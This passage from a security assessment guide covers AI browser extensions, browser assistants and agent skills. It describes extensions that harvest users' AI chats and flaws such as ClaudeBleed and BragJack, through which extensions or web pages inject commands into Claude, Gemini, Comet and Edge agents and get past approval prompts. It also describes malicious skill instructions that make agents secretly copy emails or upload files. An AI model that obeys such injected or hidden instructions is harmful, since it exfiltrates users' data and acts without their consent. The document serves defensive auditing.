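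Filling in the table also takes less guesswork than assigning scores. Two assessors may disagree about whether a mailbox deserves a 3 or a 4, but they can settle whether the assistant can read it by checking its permissions and trying it. If they disagree about an entry in the table, as they might about replies to other extensions, they know what to test.

A plain table suits a decision about one product, or a comparison between products with different functions. It becomes unwieldy when an organisation has several hundred tool servers or a backlog of a thousand findings, and a score is then a reasonable way to decide which to look at first. A team that recalculates the score with the same weights at every release will also see when new functions raise it, and can check the table to find out which ones. OWASP is working on a companion to AIVSS that uses decision trees, in which the assessor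 answers questions and arrives at an action instead of a number.

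## Auditing what an AI browser extension can read and send

An assessor can fill in the capability table for a browser extension using its manifest file and its network traffic. Anyone who downloads the extension can read the manifest, which lists its permissions. Recording the traffic requires only an ordinary laptop and shows what the extension sends in practice. The assessor needs both because two extensions with the same permissions may send very different data.

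### The parts of an extension

A Chrome extension is a package of web pages, scripts and images that runs inside the browser. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes its four main parts. Chrome first reads the *manifest*, which gives the extension's version, names its scripts and declares its permissions. *Content scripts* run inside web pages, alongside the page's own code. They can read and change a page's contents, including text the user has typed into a form, and can type into an AI assistant's chat box, but they can use few of the browser's other functions. The *service worker* runs in the background, outside any page, and can use every browser function the manifest lists and contact outside servers. The *popup* is the small window that opens when the user clicks the extension's icon.

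Content scripts and the service worker pass messages to each other. When the user asks a typical assistant for a summary, a content script copies the page's text and passes it to the service worker, which sends it to the developer's server. Spying extensions use the same route, so an auditor can't identify them by the structure of their code.

Extensions have two kinds of permissions. *API permissions* give access to browser functions, such as reading cookies or listing open tabs. *Host permissions* name the websites on which the extension may act, and the pattern `<all_urls>` covers every site. An assessor should read the two together. Permission to read cookies matters little if the extension can act only on a weather site, but an extension with access to every site can read the cookies that keep the user logged in to a bank.

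### What Manifest V3 stops

Google has moved Chrome extensions to Manifest V3, the third version of the manifest format. It requires an extension to include all its code in the package that the store reviews. The extension can't download and run JavaScript, or assemble new code from text while running. The browser starts the extension's service worker in response to events and stops it when it is idle, whereas background pages in the previous version could run all the time. To block or alter web requests, an extension must now give the browser a list of rules in advance, where it could previously intercept the traffic with its own code.

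None of this stops an extension from reading a page it has permission to read and sending the text to its developer, since the package can openly include the code for doing so. An extension can also still download data, such as a list of sites to copy from and instructions for finding the messages on them, so what it collects can change without any change to its code.

Scripts inside a page can also access much of the traffic that the new rules were meant to protect. The security firm Koi found that Urban VPN Proxy, a free VPN extension, inserted scripts into the pages of eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The scripts replaced the browser functions that a page uses to send and receive data, so every prompt and answer passed through the extension's code before it appeared on the screen.

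### Matching permissions to features

The assessor goes through the manifest entry by entry and writes down which feature needs each one. For the hypothetical mail-and-web assistant, the questions might be these:

| Manifest entry | What it allows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Host permission for all sites | Reading and changing any page | Does a feature need every site, or only the page where the user clicks? |
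| Content scripts and the sites they match | Running code in those pages when they load | Why run on pages where nobody has called the assistant? |
| `tabs` | Seeing the address and title of every open tab | Which feature uses the list? |
| `cookies` | Reading cookies on permitted sites, including login cookies | Why would summarising or drafting need this? |
| `scripting` | Inserting more scripts into permitted pages | Which scripts, and on which sites? |
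| `declarativeNetRequest` | Blocking or redirecting web requests | This is normal in an ad blocker, but why would an assistant need it? |
| `chrome_settings_overrides` | Changing the default search engine | Where does a search go first? |

The developer should explain or remove any entry that no feature needs. Sometimes a narrower permission would do. Chrome's `activeTab`, for example, gives access to the current page only after the user clicks the extension, which is enough for a summary button.

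This check catches extensions that request more access than their features need, but it can't show that the others are safe. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions, with more than 900,000 users between them, that copied a real product from a company called AITOPIA. The product adds a sidebar to any website for chatting with several models. This requires access to every site, so the permission would pass the check. The copies also used that access to collect users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with the address of every open tab.

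A short permission list doesn't show that an extension is safe. Perplexity Search, one of the malicious extensions that Seetharam and colleagues examined, changed Chrome's search settings so that prompts typed into the address bar went to the attacker's server. The server recorded each prompt and forwarded the user to the real Perplexity, so the user saw the expected answer. The extension needed no access to any page to do this. The setting is separate from the manifest's two permission lists, so an assessor who reads only those lists would miss it. Perplexity's official extension uses the same setting legitimately, so an assessor can distinguish the two only by the address that receives the searches.

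Broad access is common among respectable extensions too. Incogni, which sells privacy services, examined 442 AI extensions for Chrome and found that 52% collected user data, according to The News International's *Grammarly and QuillBot flagged as privacy risks, study finds*. Incogni thought Grammarly and QuillBot were unlikely to be malicious but ranked them highest among the most downloaded tools for their potential effect on privacy. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026) reported that OpenAI updated its Chrome extension in October 2026 to let users draw on information from their open tabs. An assessor should therefore record *threat*, the evidence that the developer means harm, separately from *exposure*, how much harm the extension could do whatever the developer intends.

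### Recording the traffic

Websites and browsers encrypt what they exchange, so the assessor needs a proxy that can decrypt it. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used Mitmproxy, an open-source tool. They added the proxy's certificate to the ones Chrome trusts so that the proxy could decrypt, record and forward every request. They started each experiment with a new browser profile, installed one assistant from the store, and opened a new account where the service allowed it.

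A program then sorted the requests, counting those to the assistant's own domain as first-party and the rest as third-party. Requests from a service worker carry the extension's ID in a header, so the program could separate them from requests made by the page. Scripts that an extension inserts into a page may send data without that ID, so it helps to repeat the same steps in a profile without the extension and compare the two recordings.

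The researchers used their own accounts, including a health portal and a bank. A page of invented private data is safer and more informative. The tester puts a different made-up string in the visible text, far down the page, in the page's URL, and in a form field that they fill in but never submit. Searching the recorded traffic for each string then shows which parts of the page left the browser. The tester should first leave the page open without touching the extension, to see what is sent without a request from the user. They should then run a web search, ask for a summary, and finally ask a question about the page.

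Many extensions that copy AI chats act only on particular sites, so a test page alone would miss them. The two that OX Security found looked for "chatgpt" or "deepseek" in the page's address. The tester should therefore also hold a made-up conversation on each AI service that the organisation's staff use. Those two extensions sent their data every 30 minutes, so a five-minute recording could have missed the transfer.

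They also encoded it, and Urban VPN Proxy compressed its captures, so the assessor has to decode the recording before searching it. Some data will stay unreadable even after decoding. Prompt Optimizer - SecondBrain, an extension with about 100,000 users, encrypted the chats it copied before sending them, according to 24tv.ua's *Шпигун у браузері*. If an extension sends a large encrypted message soon after each chat and the developer can't explain it, that is enough reason to refuse approval.

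A repeatable test can cover many products. In *Spying Chrome Extensions*, qcontinuum developed a test for Chrome extensions that leak browsing data and reported 287 such extensions, with 37 million users.

### What ten assistants sent

Vekaria and colleagues tested ten popular assistants, from Sider (4 million installs) to Copilot: AI Assistant (30,000), on twenty websites each, for a total of 200 tests. Ten of the sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten held private information behind a login, such as email, medical records and student grades. On each site, the tester opened the relevant page, asked the assistant to summarize it, and then asked a question about its content.

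Nine of the ten assistants sent requests to their own servers, which passed them on to a model, so both the assistant's developer and the model provider see the user's data. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, worked from the browser through the user's own ChatGPT account. None of the ten appeared to monitor scrolling, clicks or navigation when the user wasn't using it. However, Sider and Copilot responded automatically whenever the user ran a web search, and three others did so some of the time.

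An assistant that does its summarising on a server has to send the page's text there, and the testers had asked for a summary. More worryingly, several assistants did this on a university health portal and a student records system without any safeguard, then answered questions about the patient's medical history. Vekaria and colleagues' claim that this violates two US privacy laws, HIPAA and FERPA, is doubtful because those laws mainly bind health providers, insurers and schools, rather than tools that patients or students install themselves.

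The paper is inconsistent about which assistants collected full pages. According to the results, Harpa did so on all twenty sites, and Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica could extract page contents on all twenty. But the conclusion lists only Harpa and Copilot. The paper is clearer that only Merlin also recorded what the user had entered in web forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax authority's refund page, data that an assistant doesn't need to summarize a page.

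The assistants often gave incomplete or wrong answers about private pages, for example about amounts on a bank's site. Vekaria and colleagues attribute this partly to developers handling such pages carefully, but they also found that the assistants failed to read certain page elements. A poor answer about a bank account is therefore weak evidence that the developer chose to protect that data.

Two assistants had real safeguards. Perplexity's sent only the page's address, and the company's server fetched the page. The server wasn't logged in as the user, so it couldn't open private pages. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website.

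Some data also went to trackers. Merlin sent the user's questions, word for word, to Google Analytics, and both Merlin and Sider sent it user identifiers. TinaMind sent user and chat identifiers to a related Google address. Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Harpa and Copilot also stored the whole chat history in the browser and sent it to their own servers with every new question, so medical details the user typed a month ago could be sent again with a question about a recipe.

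### Testing for a profile of the user

The same researchers tested whether the assistants remembered what they learned. They invented a rich man from Southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked equestrian sports. After revealing each of these five facts, they asked a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the user was rich. They then repeated all five questions in one prompt, and asked for three holiday activities to see whether any involved horses. They repeated these last two prompts in a new browser tab, ran every test three times and reported the majority answer.

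The tester revealed the facts in three ways. In the search test, they typed the facts into Google or told the assistant directly. In the browsing test, they only visited ten web pages that hinted at the facts. In the third test, they also asked for a summary of each page. In a control run, the tester asked the questions without revealing anything.

After the search test, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider answered all five individual questions correctly and suggested an activity with horses, even in a new tab. The new tab matters because any chatbot can repeat what a user told it earlier in the same chat. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong sign of profiling.

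The evidence from ordinary browsing is much weaker. Monica and Sider answered yes about age and interests even in the control run, and their answers were the same after browsing, so the test detected no effect from browsing. Copilot did better after summaries than in its control run, getting location and interests right, which suggests that it kept something from the pages. An assessor who repeats the test should include the control run, because some assistants answer yes even when they have no information about the user. When the researchers had to reuse an account, they deleted its history between experiments, but they couldn't check whether the companies also deleted it from their servers.

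### Comparing the traffic with the promises

The next step is to compare the recording with the store listing, the consent screen and the privacy policy. These can contradict one another. Harpa stated on its store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata", but its data disclosures, as listed by Vekaria and colleagues, included web history and website content. Merlin disclosed collecting personal information and location, but not the website content it was sending. Perplexity declared no data collection, although its extension sent page addresses and questions to the company.

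Urban VPN Proxy is the largest case of this kind. It had 6 million users on Chrome, a rating of 4.7 out of 5, and Google's "Featured" badge, which the store awards only after a review. According to Koi, the extension began copying AI chats with version 5.5.0 on July 9, 2025. The copying was on by default and continued when the VPN was disconnected. Users could stop it only by disabling or removing the extension. Koi found the same code in seven more listings from the same publisher on the Chrome and Edge stores. Together, the eight listings had more than 8 million users, and seven carried Featured badges.

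Urban VPN's consent screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the monitoring as protection. Its privacy policy, which Jacobs puts at 6,000 words in *These popular browser extensions protecting your AI chats were actually copying them*, said the company disclosed prompts for marketing analytics and shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. The store listing said the developer did not sell user data outside approved uses. People who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent screen, because Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically.

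The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) dates the policy's wording on AI prompts to June 25, 2025, two weeks before the extension's new version was released. Anyone comparing versions of the policy could have anticipated the change.

The two AITOPIA copies went further and lied to users. They asked users to let them collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" but took complete conversations, and one of their privacy policies said the information stayed in the browser. SecondBrain's store listing said it collected no data, according to 24tv.ua, but it copied chats on nine AI platforms, including the business version of Microsoft's Copilot. Its configuration also reset the user's consent to "on" every time it started.

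By contrast, the web analytics company Similarweb disclosed nearly everything. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May 2025 its extension, which has about 1 million users, gained the ability to monitor AI conversations. In a policy update on December 30, the company said it collected prompts, uploaded files and the AI's answers, and acknowledged that these might include some sensitive data. A pop-up with the full terms followed on January 1. The security firm Secure Annex, which calls this kind of collection "prompt poaching", also found it in Sensor Tower's Stayfocusd, which has 600,000 users.

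Similarweb's traffic matches its privacy policy, so this step alone would not flag a problem. But a match only shows that the developer has been honest. The organisation still has to decide whether to let an outside company receive its employees' prompts and files in return for traffic statistics, and most workplaces should refuse.

### How many are malicious

Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks looked for deliberately harmful extensions among 5,551 Chrome extensions released between January 1 and September 15, 2025, with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They checked each extension's publisher, age, reviews and code, and the servers it contacted, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported before, 2.8% of the total. They added 187 from earlier public reports, for a combined set of 341.

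The paper also reports that 29 extensions had a generative AI theme, but it counts them among the 341 in one place and among the 154 in another. Its list of them has 30 entries, 18 from earlier reports and 12 that the team discovered, so the figure must refer to the combined 341 and is off by one.

The 2.8% doesn't measure the risk to a typical user, because some of the malicious extensions had hardly any users, including one with 26. The team treated a low number of installs, a recent release and an unknown publisher as warning signs. Urban VPN Proxy, with 6 million users and a Featured badge, would have lacked most of these signs.

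Calling an extension malicious can also be a matter of judgement. Supersonic AI, the extension with 26 users, offered to summarise and answer email. It sent each email's text to its own server as soon as the user opened it, and one message in the test contained a login code. Seetharam and colleagues classify this as data theft and suspect that the extension's reviews were fake. But the advertised summaries would need much the same traffic, and Vekaria and colleagues recorded similar behaviour from assistants with millions of users. The assessor can refuse the extension without settling the question of intent, because it sends every opened email, including any login codes, to an unknown company.

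### Repeating the audit

An audit applies only to the version tested. Seetharam and colleagues compared successive versions of DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant, an imitation of the real DeepSeek service. The first two were harmless, but version 3.0.1 added contact with a malicious server. It also scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, so almost every line looked new and the important change was hard to find. Comparing the recorded traffic of two versions avoids that problem, because a new destination stands out even if the developer has rewritten the code.

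An honest developer's extension can also change, for instance if the developer sells it or an attacker takes over the developer's account. The assessor should therefore keep the test page, the invented conversations and the old recordings, and run the same steps on every new version before staff receive it.

Testing each update isn't enough, because an extension's behaviour can change between updates. Similarweb's extension loaded a configuration file from a server, with separate instructions for reading ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. In June 2026, researchers at MalExt Sentry found two working ad blockers, with about 90,000 users, that recorded conversations on eight AI platforms, according to Notebookcheck. Cybersecurity News reports that their operator could add AI services to the list of targets from a server without issuing an update. The assessor should regularly retest the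 traffic of any extension that downloads its configuration, and save the configuration file each time to see what has changed.

### Google's response and the store's rules

OX Security reported the two AITOPIA copies to Google on December 29, 2025, and Google replied the next day that it was reviewing the matter. The Hacker News later found that people could still download both extensions, though one had lost its Featured badge. Both were gone by the time SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*. Microsoft later found activity from this kind of extension in more than 20,000 organisations' accounts. Urban VPN Proxy was still in the store, with its Featured badge, when Koi published its findings.

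Google's rules already prohibited much of this. *Limited Use* allows an extension to collect browsing activity, even if anonymised, only for a feature that is visible to users and prominently described on the store page. *Updated Privacy Policy & Secure Handling Requirements* prohibits collecting browsing activity to target advertising or make money from it in other ways. According to Koi, the rules also forbid selling user data to data brokers.

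*Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced on July 1 that Google would tighten its rules for extensions from August 1. Developers may now collect only the data strictly necessary for the extension's single stated purpose, and CyberInsider (2026) notes that this excludes collecting extra data for analytics, advertising or possible future features. Android Authority adds that developers must disclose even the data their main feature needs, and must tell users if their practices change after installation. Urban VPN's silent update would clearly break the rule about telling users of changes.

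The new wording gives an assessor firmer grounds for rejecting an extension, but its effect depends on how the developer describes the extension's purpose. Similarweb's terms say that it collects AI conversations to provide the traffic analysis that users expect from the service. If the store accepts traffic analysis as the single purpose, the company can argue that it needs the conversations. In January 2026, before the change, Secure Annex's John Tuckner told The Hacker News that it was unclear whether such collection broke the rules on single purpose and on loading code dynamically. Without waiting for Google to settle the question, an organisation can ban extensions that send staff conversations with AI services to a third party, and use the traffic test to enforce the ban.

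## Checking what can give commands to a browser assistant

Some extensions can send requests to a user's AI assistant as well as copy the user's conversations. Such an extension can use the assistant's access to every account the user is logged in to. An assessor therefore needs to know which programs can give the assistant commands, and how the assistant distinguishes them from the user.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how such assistants usually work. One part runs in the browser, where it can see the screen and take actions. The model runs on the vendor's servers and directs that part through a trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome's assistant. Commands may also come from the panel where the user types, buttons on the vendor's site, other extensions, or a link that contains a prompt. In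 October 2025, the security firm LayerX showed that such a link could make Perplexity's Comet browser send out data from connected services. Perplexity first classified the report as having no security impact, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*

For each path, the assessor checks who may send commands, how the assistant identifies the sender, whether an approval covers only one action, and whether the software can tell a user's click from a scripted one. These paths are a separate problem from instructions hidden in pages and mail because the attacker's text arrives as the user's own request, so training a model to distrust web content doesn't help.

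### Who may send commands

Claude's Chrome extension, which had more than 3 million users, used to accept prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai. Anthropic had built this function for a demonstration shown to new users. One subdomain hosted CAPTCHA puzzles from Arkose Labs, and an old version of Arkose's code was still online. Koi found that any website could use a flaw in that old code to send Claude instructions. The user only had to visit a hostile page, and the attack worked without a click or an extension of the attacker's own. In Koi's demonstration, the page obtained lasting access to the user's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

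Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025. Anthropic confirmed it within a day, and on January 15 restricted the sender to the exact address claude.ai. Arkose Labs repaired its page on February 19, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. Koi retested everything five days later, found it fixed, and made the flaw public in March 2026. Users need version 1.0.41 or later of the extension.

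Comet had a similar weakness. Its agent accepted commands from several Perplexity domains, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one, according to Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026). Gal Weizman of Forever Security used an extension to inject code into the test site. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the last five emails in a test account and sent the summary to another address, as described in Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*.

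The assessor should find out who controls every address on the list of permitted senders. The vendor needs to explain any wildcards, forgotten test sites or pages run by suppliers on that list.

### How the assistant identifies the sender

Even checking for an exact address doesn't show which script sent a command, because other extensions can run scripts in the same page. LayerX found that Claude's extension trusted any script running on claude.ai without checking whose it was, a flaw LayerX named ClaudeBleed. LayerX's test extension declared no permissions, yet it could make Claude share a private Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository, and send a summary of the user's last five emails, then delete the sent message.

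LayerX reported this on April 27, 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming release would remove the function that received the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept the function and added approval requests. AI Central reports that LayerX got past these within three hours. In May, Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks instead of letting them send any text, which greatly reduced the possible harm but didn't verify who was calling.

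LayerX recommends that the extension require signed requests and accept messages from named extensions rather than web addresses. Signing may not be enough if the page holds the key, because another script in the page might be able to use it. Accepting commands only from the assistant's own side panel, which Chrome isolates from other extensions, would be safer if the panel doesn't load a web page that extensions can alter.

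Chrome's Gemini panel loaded the same Gemini web app that users can open in an ordinary tab, but Chrome gave the copy in the panel extra powers. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with `declarativeNetRequest`, the permission for altering web traffic, could put its own code into that copy. Once the user opened the panel, the code could turn on the camera and microphone without consent, read local files, take screenshots of other tabs and display a fake login page. Extensions are allowed to change the Gemini page in a tab, but Chrome should have stopped them from changing the copy in the panel.

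Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on October 23, 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026 with Chrome 143.0.7499.192. The flaw is CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 8.8 out of 10.

An attacker may be able to command an assistant from a web page, without a malicious extension. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, tested two open-source browsers with built-in agents and seven extensions, including Sider. They assumed that a hostile page had already used a memory flaw to take over the browser process displaying it. All nine products then accepted forged prompts from that process, because the part running the agent did not check where a prompt came from. All nine also exposed stored data, which can include past conversations and the keys for model services.

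This attack takes more skill than publishing an extension, but the takeover it starts from is realistic. According to Lee and colleagues, Chrome had on average at least one known flaw every two months from 2023 to 2025 that allowed such a takeover. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that many AI browsers are weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source code they are built on. An assessor should therefore record the Chromium version as well as the browser's own version. Lee and colleagues recommend limiting the damage from a takeover by having the agent verify the source of each prompt and restrict which processes can read its stored data.

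### BragJack's five products

In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, a set of tests by Weizman that extended the Gemini finding to four more products. The browser extension used in the tests needed two common permissions, `declarativeNetRequest` and permission to change web pages. The table uses the company's results as reported by The Hacker News.

| Product | What the extension could do | CVE, severity and fix | Reward paid |
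|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8, fixed in 143.0.7499.192 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, take screenshots | No CVE | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control the agent | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2, fixed in 150.0.4078.48 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | No CVE | $900 |
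| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | No CVE | $600 |

Forever Security considered Comet the worst case. An assessor who searched only for CVEs would find the milder Edge flaw but miss the one in Comet. The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account, though Perplexity paid a $7,000 reward, which suggests that the company took the report seriously. Хакер lists fixed versions only for Chrome and Edge, so an assessor should ask the other three vendors which version fixes the flaw and then test it. The findings are demonstrations, and nobody has reported such attacks in the wild.

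### Whether an approval covers one action

Claude's extension asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending email. In the version LayerX first tested, the script that sent a command could also send the approval. Claude eventually accepted a general yes, even when it had asked for a specific answer. LayerX recommends tying each approval to a specific action and making it valid only once, so that permission to send one message to a colleague can't cover a second message or a different recipient.

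The user also needs to see what they are approving. LayerX changed the labels on a page so that a button for sharing a file looked harmless to Claude, which then clicked it. An approval box should name the file and the recipient, and take these details from somewhere other than the page's labels. This is hard for an assistant that works by clicking, because its software may detect only that it is about to press a button. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) recommends that services such as Drive and Gmail require a fresh login before sensitive actions, a check that still works if someone has taken over the assistant.

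The approvals added in version 1.0.70 appeared in the side panel, where another extension couldn't click them, but users could turn them off by choosing "Act without asking". LayerX also found a way to start a separate session in that mode even when the user had chosen to be asked, so a setting like this needs the same protection as the actions it permits.

Edge's flaw also involved a change of mode. Microsoft separates a Think mode from a Do mode, in which the agent can act. According to Хакер, Weizman found a timing error that let an extension insert a prompt during the switch between them. Software can avoid this kind of error by rechecking the mode and the source of the prompt before each action.

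### Telling a person's click from a script's

By July 2026, outsiders could use a button on claude.ai to start only nine fixed tasks in Claude's extension. Three tasks were practice exercises, three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a person had clicked the button. Browsers record whether each click is real or scripted in a property called `isTrusted`, so one line of code could have rejected scripted clicks. Without that check, any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could start a task.

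In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on. The Gmail task could also act on messages, finding promotional ones and clicking their unsubscribe links, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*.

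Manifold had reported the flaw on May 21, along with a second one. In the second, the side panel read its permission mode from its own web address, so an address with the right setting made it skip every approval. Anthropic closed the click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. It closed the other because only the extension could create such an address, and did so only for tasks the user had told it to run unattended. That is a fair reason for a lower severity rating, but a future flaw that let an outsider set the address would remove the approval step. Manifold's fix is to always start the panel in the mode that asks for approval.

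The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80 and found both problems still there, with no patch as of July 14.

Anthropic made the extension generally available in August. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, and Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs* reports that Claude asks before making purchases or sharing personal information. The classifier should help against instructions hidden in a page, but if a script has forged the original request, the resulting actions will match it. The announcement doesn't mention commands from other extensions, so an assessor should repeat the click test on the current version.

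Checking `isTrusted` wouldn't be enough either, because a script that controls the page can change what a button appears to do and wait for the user to click it. Buttons that start sensitive tasks are safer in the assistant's own panel.

Text in an assistant's prompt box may not come from the user. In 2025, LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that browser extensions with no special permissions could read and edit what users typed into AI services. One test extension queried ChatGPT in a background tab, sent out the answers and deleted the chat. Another used the Gemini sidebar in Google Workspace to retrieve emails, contacts and files, including files other people had shared with the user. LayerX reported the Gemini case to Google but doesn't mention a fix.

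A complete fix is unlikely while these prompt boxes are part of ordinary web pages, which extensions are allowed to change. Legitimate products such as Prompt Archer and PromptFolder depend on this ability. LayerX warns that scores based on permissions will rate such an extension as low risk. However, the extension's manifest lists the sites where its scripts run, and an organisation can use that list to restrict which extensions run on its AI services, including internal chatbots.

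### How much the assistant adds to a malicious extension

Most of these attacks need a malicious extension in the browser. Vendors can argue that such an extension already has wide powers, so the assistant makes little difference. Researchers reply that the assistant lets the extension do things nobody gave it permission to do. Either side can be right, depending on what the extension could do without the assistant.

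An extension with access to every site can already read an open mailbox and press its buttons, so controlling Claude adds relatively little. It mainly saves the attacker work and makes the activity harder to detect, because a legitimate assistant carries it out. But an extension that runs only on claude.ai can't normally access Gmail or GitHub, and ClaudeBleed gave it access to both. Even an extension with access to every site normally needs the user's consent to turn on the camera, and the Gemini flaw bypassed that requirement. The vendors' argument doesn't apply to Koi's finding, because that attack needed only a web page, without an extension.

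Real malware also has the powers that BragJack required. 7AI's *CRXfiltrate* describes a group of extensions in the Chrome and Edge stores, disguised as colour pickers, ad blockers and similar tools. They request access to every site and use `declarativeNetRequest` to remove pages' security protections. On a browser like Comet, such an extension might also have reached the user's local files.

An attacker needs an extension to exploit these flaws, so they are a lower priority than a flaw that any website can exploit, but they still need fixing. LayerX found that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. Where staff can install any extension, an assessor should assume that every extension allowed on the assistant's site can use the assistant's powers, unless tests show otherwise. The risk is much smaller in a managed browser with a few reviewed extensions.

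### Tests before approval

The assessor should run these tests in a separate browser profile with test accounts and repeat them after updates. The test command should be harmless, such as opening a blank page.

1. Read the list of permitted senders, and ask the vendor to justify every wildcard, test site and supplier's address.
2. Install a test extension that runs only on the assistant's website, and have it send the command. The assistant should refuse.
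3. Use the same extension to change a heading on the vendor's page. The change may appear in an ordinary tab, but not in the assistant's panel.
4. Have a script click every button that starts a task. No task should start.
5. Approve one action, then request it again with a different recipient. The assistant should ask for a new approval.
6. Turn automatic approval off during a task, then close and reopen the panel. The assistant should ask before its next action each time.

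## Reviewing plugins, tool servers and skills before installation

A browser extension's manifest limits what the extension can do, but a skill has no such limit, and a local tool server normally runs with all the permissions of the user's account. A reviewer therefore has to work out from the code and instructions what each could do once installed. This means reading the whole package, listing its capabilities, comparing them with those the author declares, and looking for dangerous combinations of them. The reviewer also has to run the package in isolation and record which parts never ran.

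For *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 6,309 skills through most of these steps in July and August 2026. They took 3,947 from a marketplace called skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner they used, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. The company keeps the scan reports and scoring instructions private, so nobody else can reproduce the results. Researchers can request selected summary tables and a list of exposure scores without names, but the company doesn't guarantee access. The study is still worth a close look because it measures malice and exposure separately on the same skills, which the authors believe nobody had done before.

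### Reading the whole package

A skill's instructions need as much attention as its code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills and labelled 632 flaws in them. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, the file of instructions that the agent reads, and only 8.5% were in scripts. One email skill told the agent to send hidden copies of messages to an outsider without asking or telling the user. A reviewer who checked only the scripts would have missed it. Other flaws in SKILL.md were commands to download and run a program, and a simple text search can find these commands.

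Reviewers should check a skill's setup steps first, because these can do harm before anyone uses the skill. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless purpose. In 34 of them (41%), the attack was in the installation and ran with the permissions of whoever installed the skill. One was disguised as a coding assistant, and its setup steps included downloading a "driver package". A reviewer shouldn't run any setup command before finding out what it downloads and who controls the source.

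Configuration files can redirect the agent. Liu and colleagues found one skill that sent all the agent's model requests through an attacker's server, and another whose preset tool server settings connected the agent to the attacker's workspace. A third used hooks, commands the agent runs automatically before or after its actions, to send the results to outside servers.

The harmful part of a package is sometimes only a few lines long. One malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate 484-line skill for presentations, with three lines added. Those lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files. If a package resembles a known one, the reviewer should compare the two line by line.

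The reviewer should also open files that nothing else refers to. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, although none of the skills' other files mention the script.

Software can help review a skill's files. Pandey and colleagues used fixed rules to find passwords and keys left in the files, commands that download and run an installer in one step, invisible characters, and programs supplied only in binary form. They also had a model read every file. A model can detect instructions that don't fit the skill's stated purpose, but a malicious author may have written the text to mislead it. Fixed rules are less able to detect such mismatches, but they give the same result every time.

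### Listing what the package can do

Next, the reviewer writes down each capability with the line of code or instruction that shows it. Pandey and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skill that uploads reports. Its instructions tell the agent to run a script, which reads a report from the user's disk, reads an access token from an environment variable (a setting that programs on the machine can read), and sends the report to an outside service. The skill can therefore run shell commands, read files, use credentials and send data out. The reviewer would ask how sensitive the reports are, what else the token gives access to, and whether the company has approved the service.

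The scanner inferred capabilities in the same way from the 6,309 skills:

| Capability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | About 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Access credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

Shell access matters most because an agent with a shell can usually do everything else in the table. A reviewer who finds it should assume that the skill can also read and write files and use the network, even if nothing in the package does so yet. Installing the skill lets its author direct the privileges the agent's session already has, without adding new ones, so the list should also name the agent and the accounts it can use.

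The same method works for tool servers. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the source code of 2,562 MCP applications for sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 (56%), system functions, such as those that start another program, in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and direct memory functions in 25 (1%). A match means only that the code contains such a call. The model may have no way to trigger it, or the server may need it, as a weather server needs the network.

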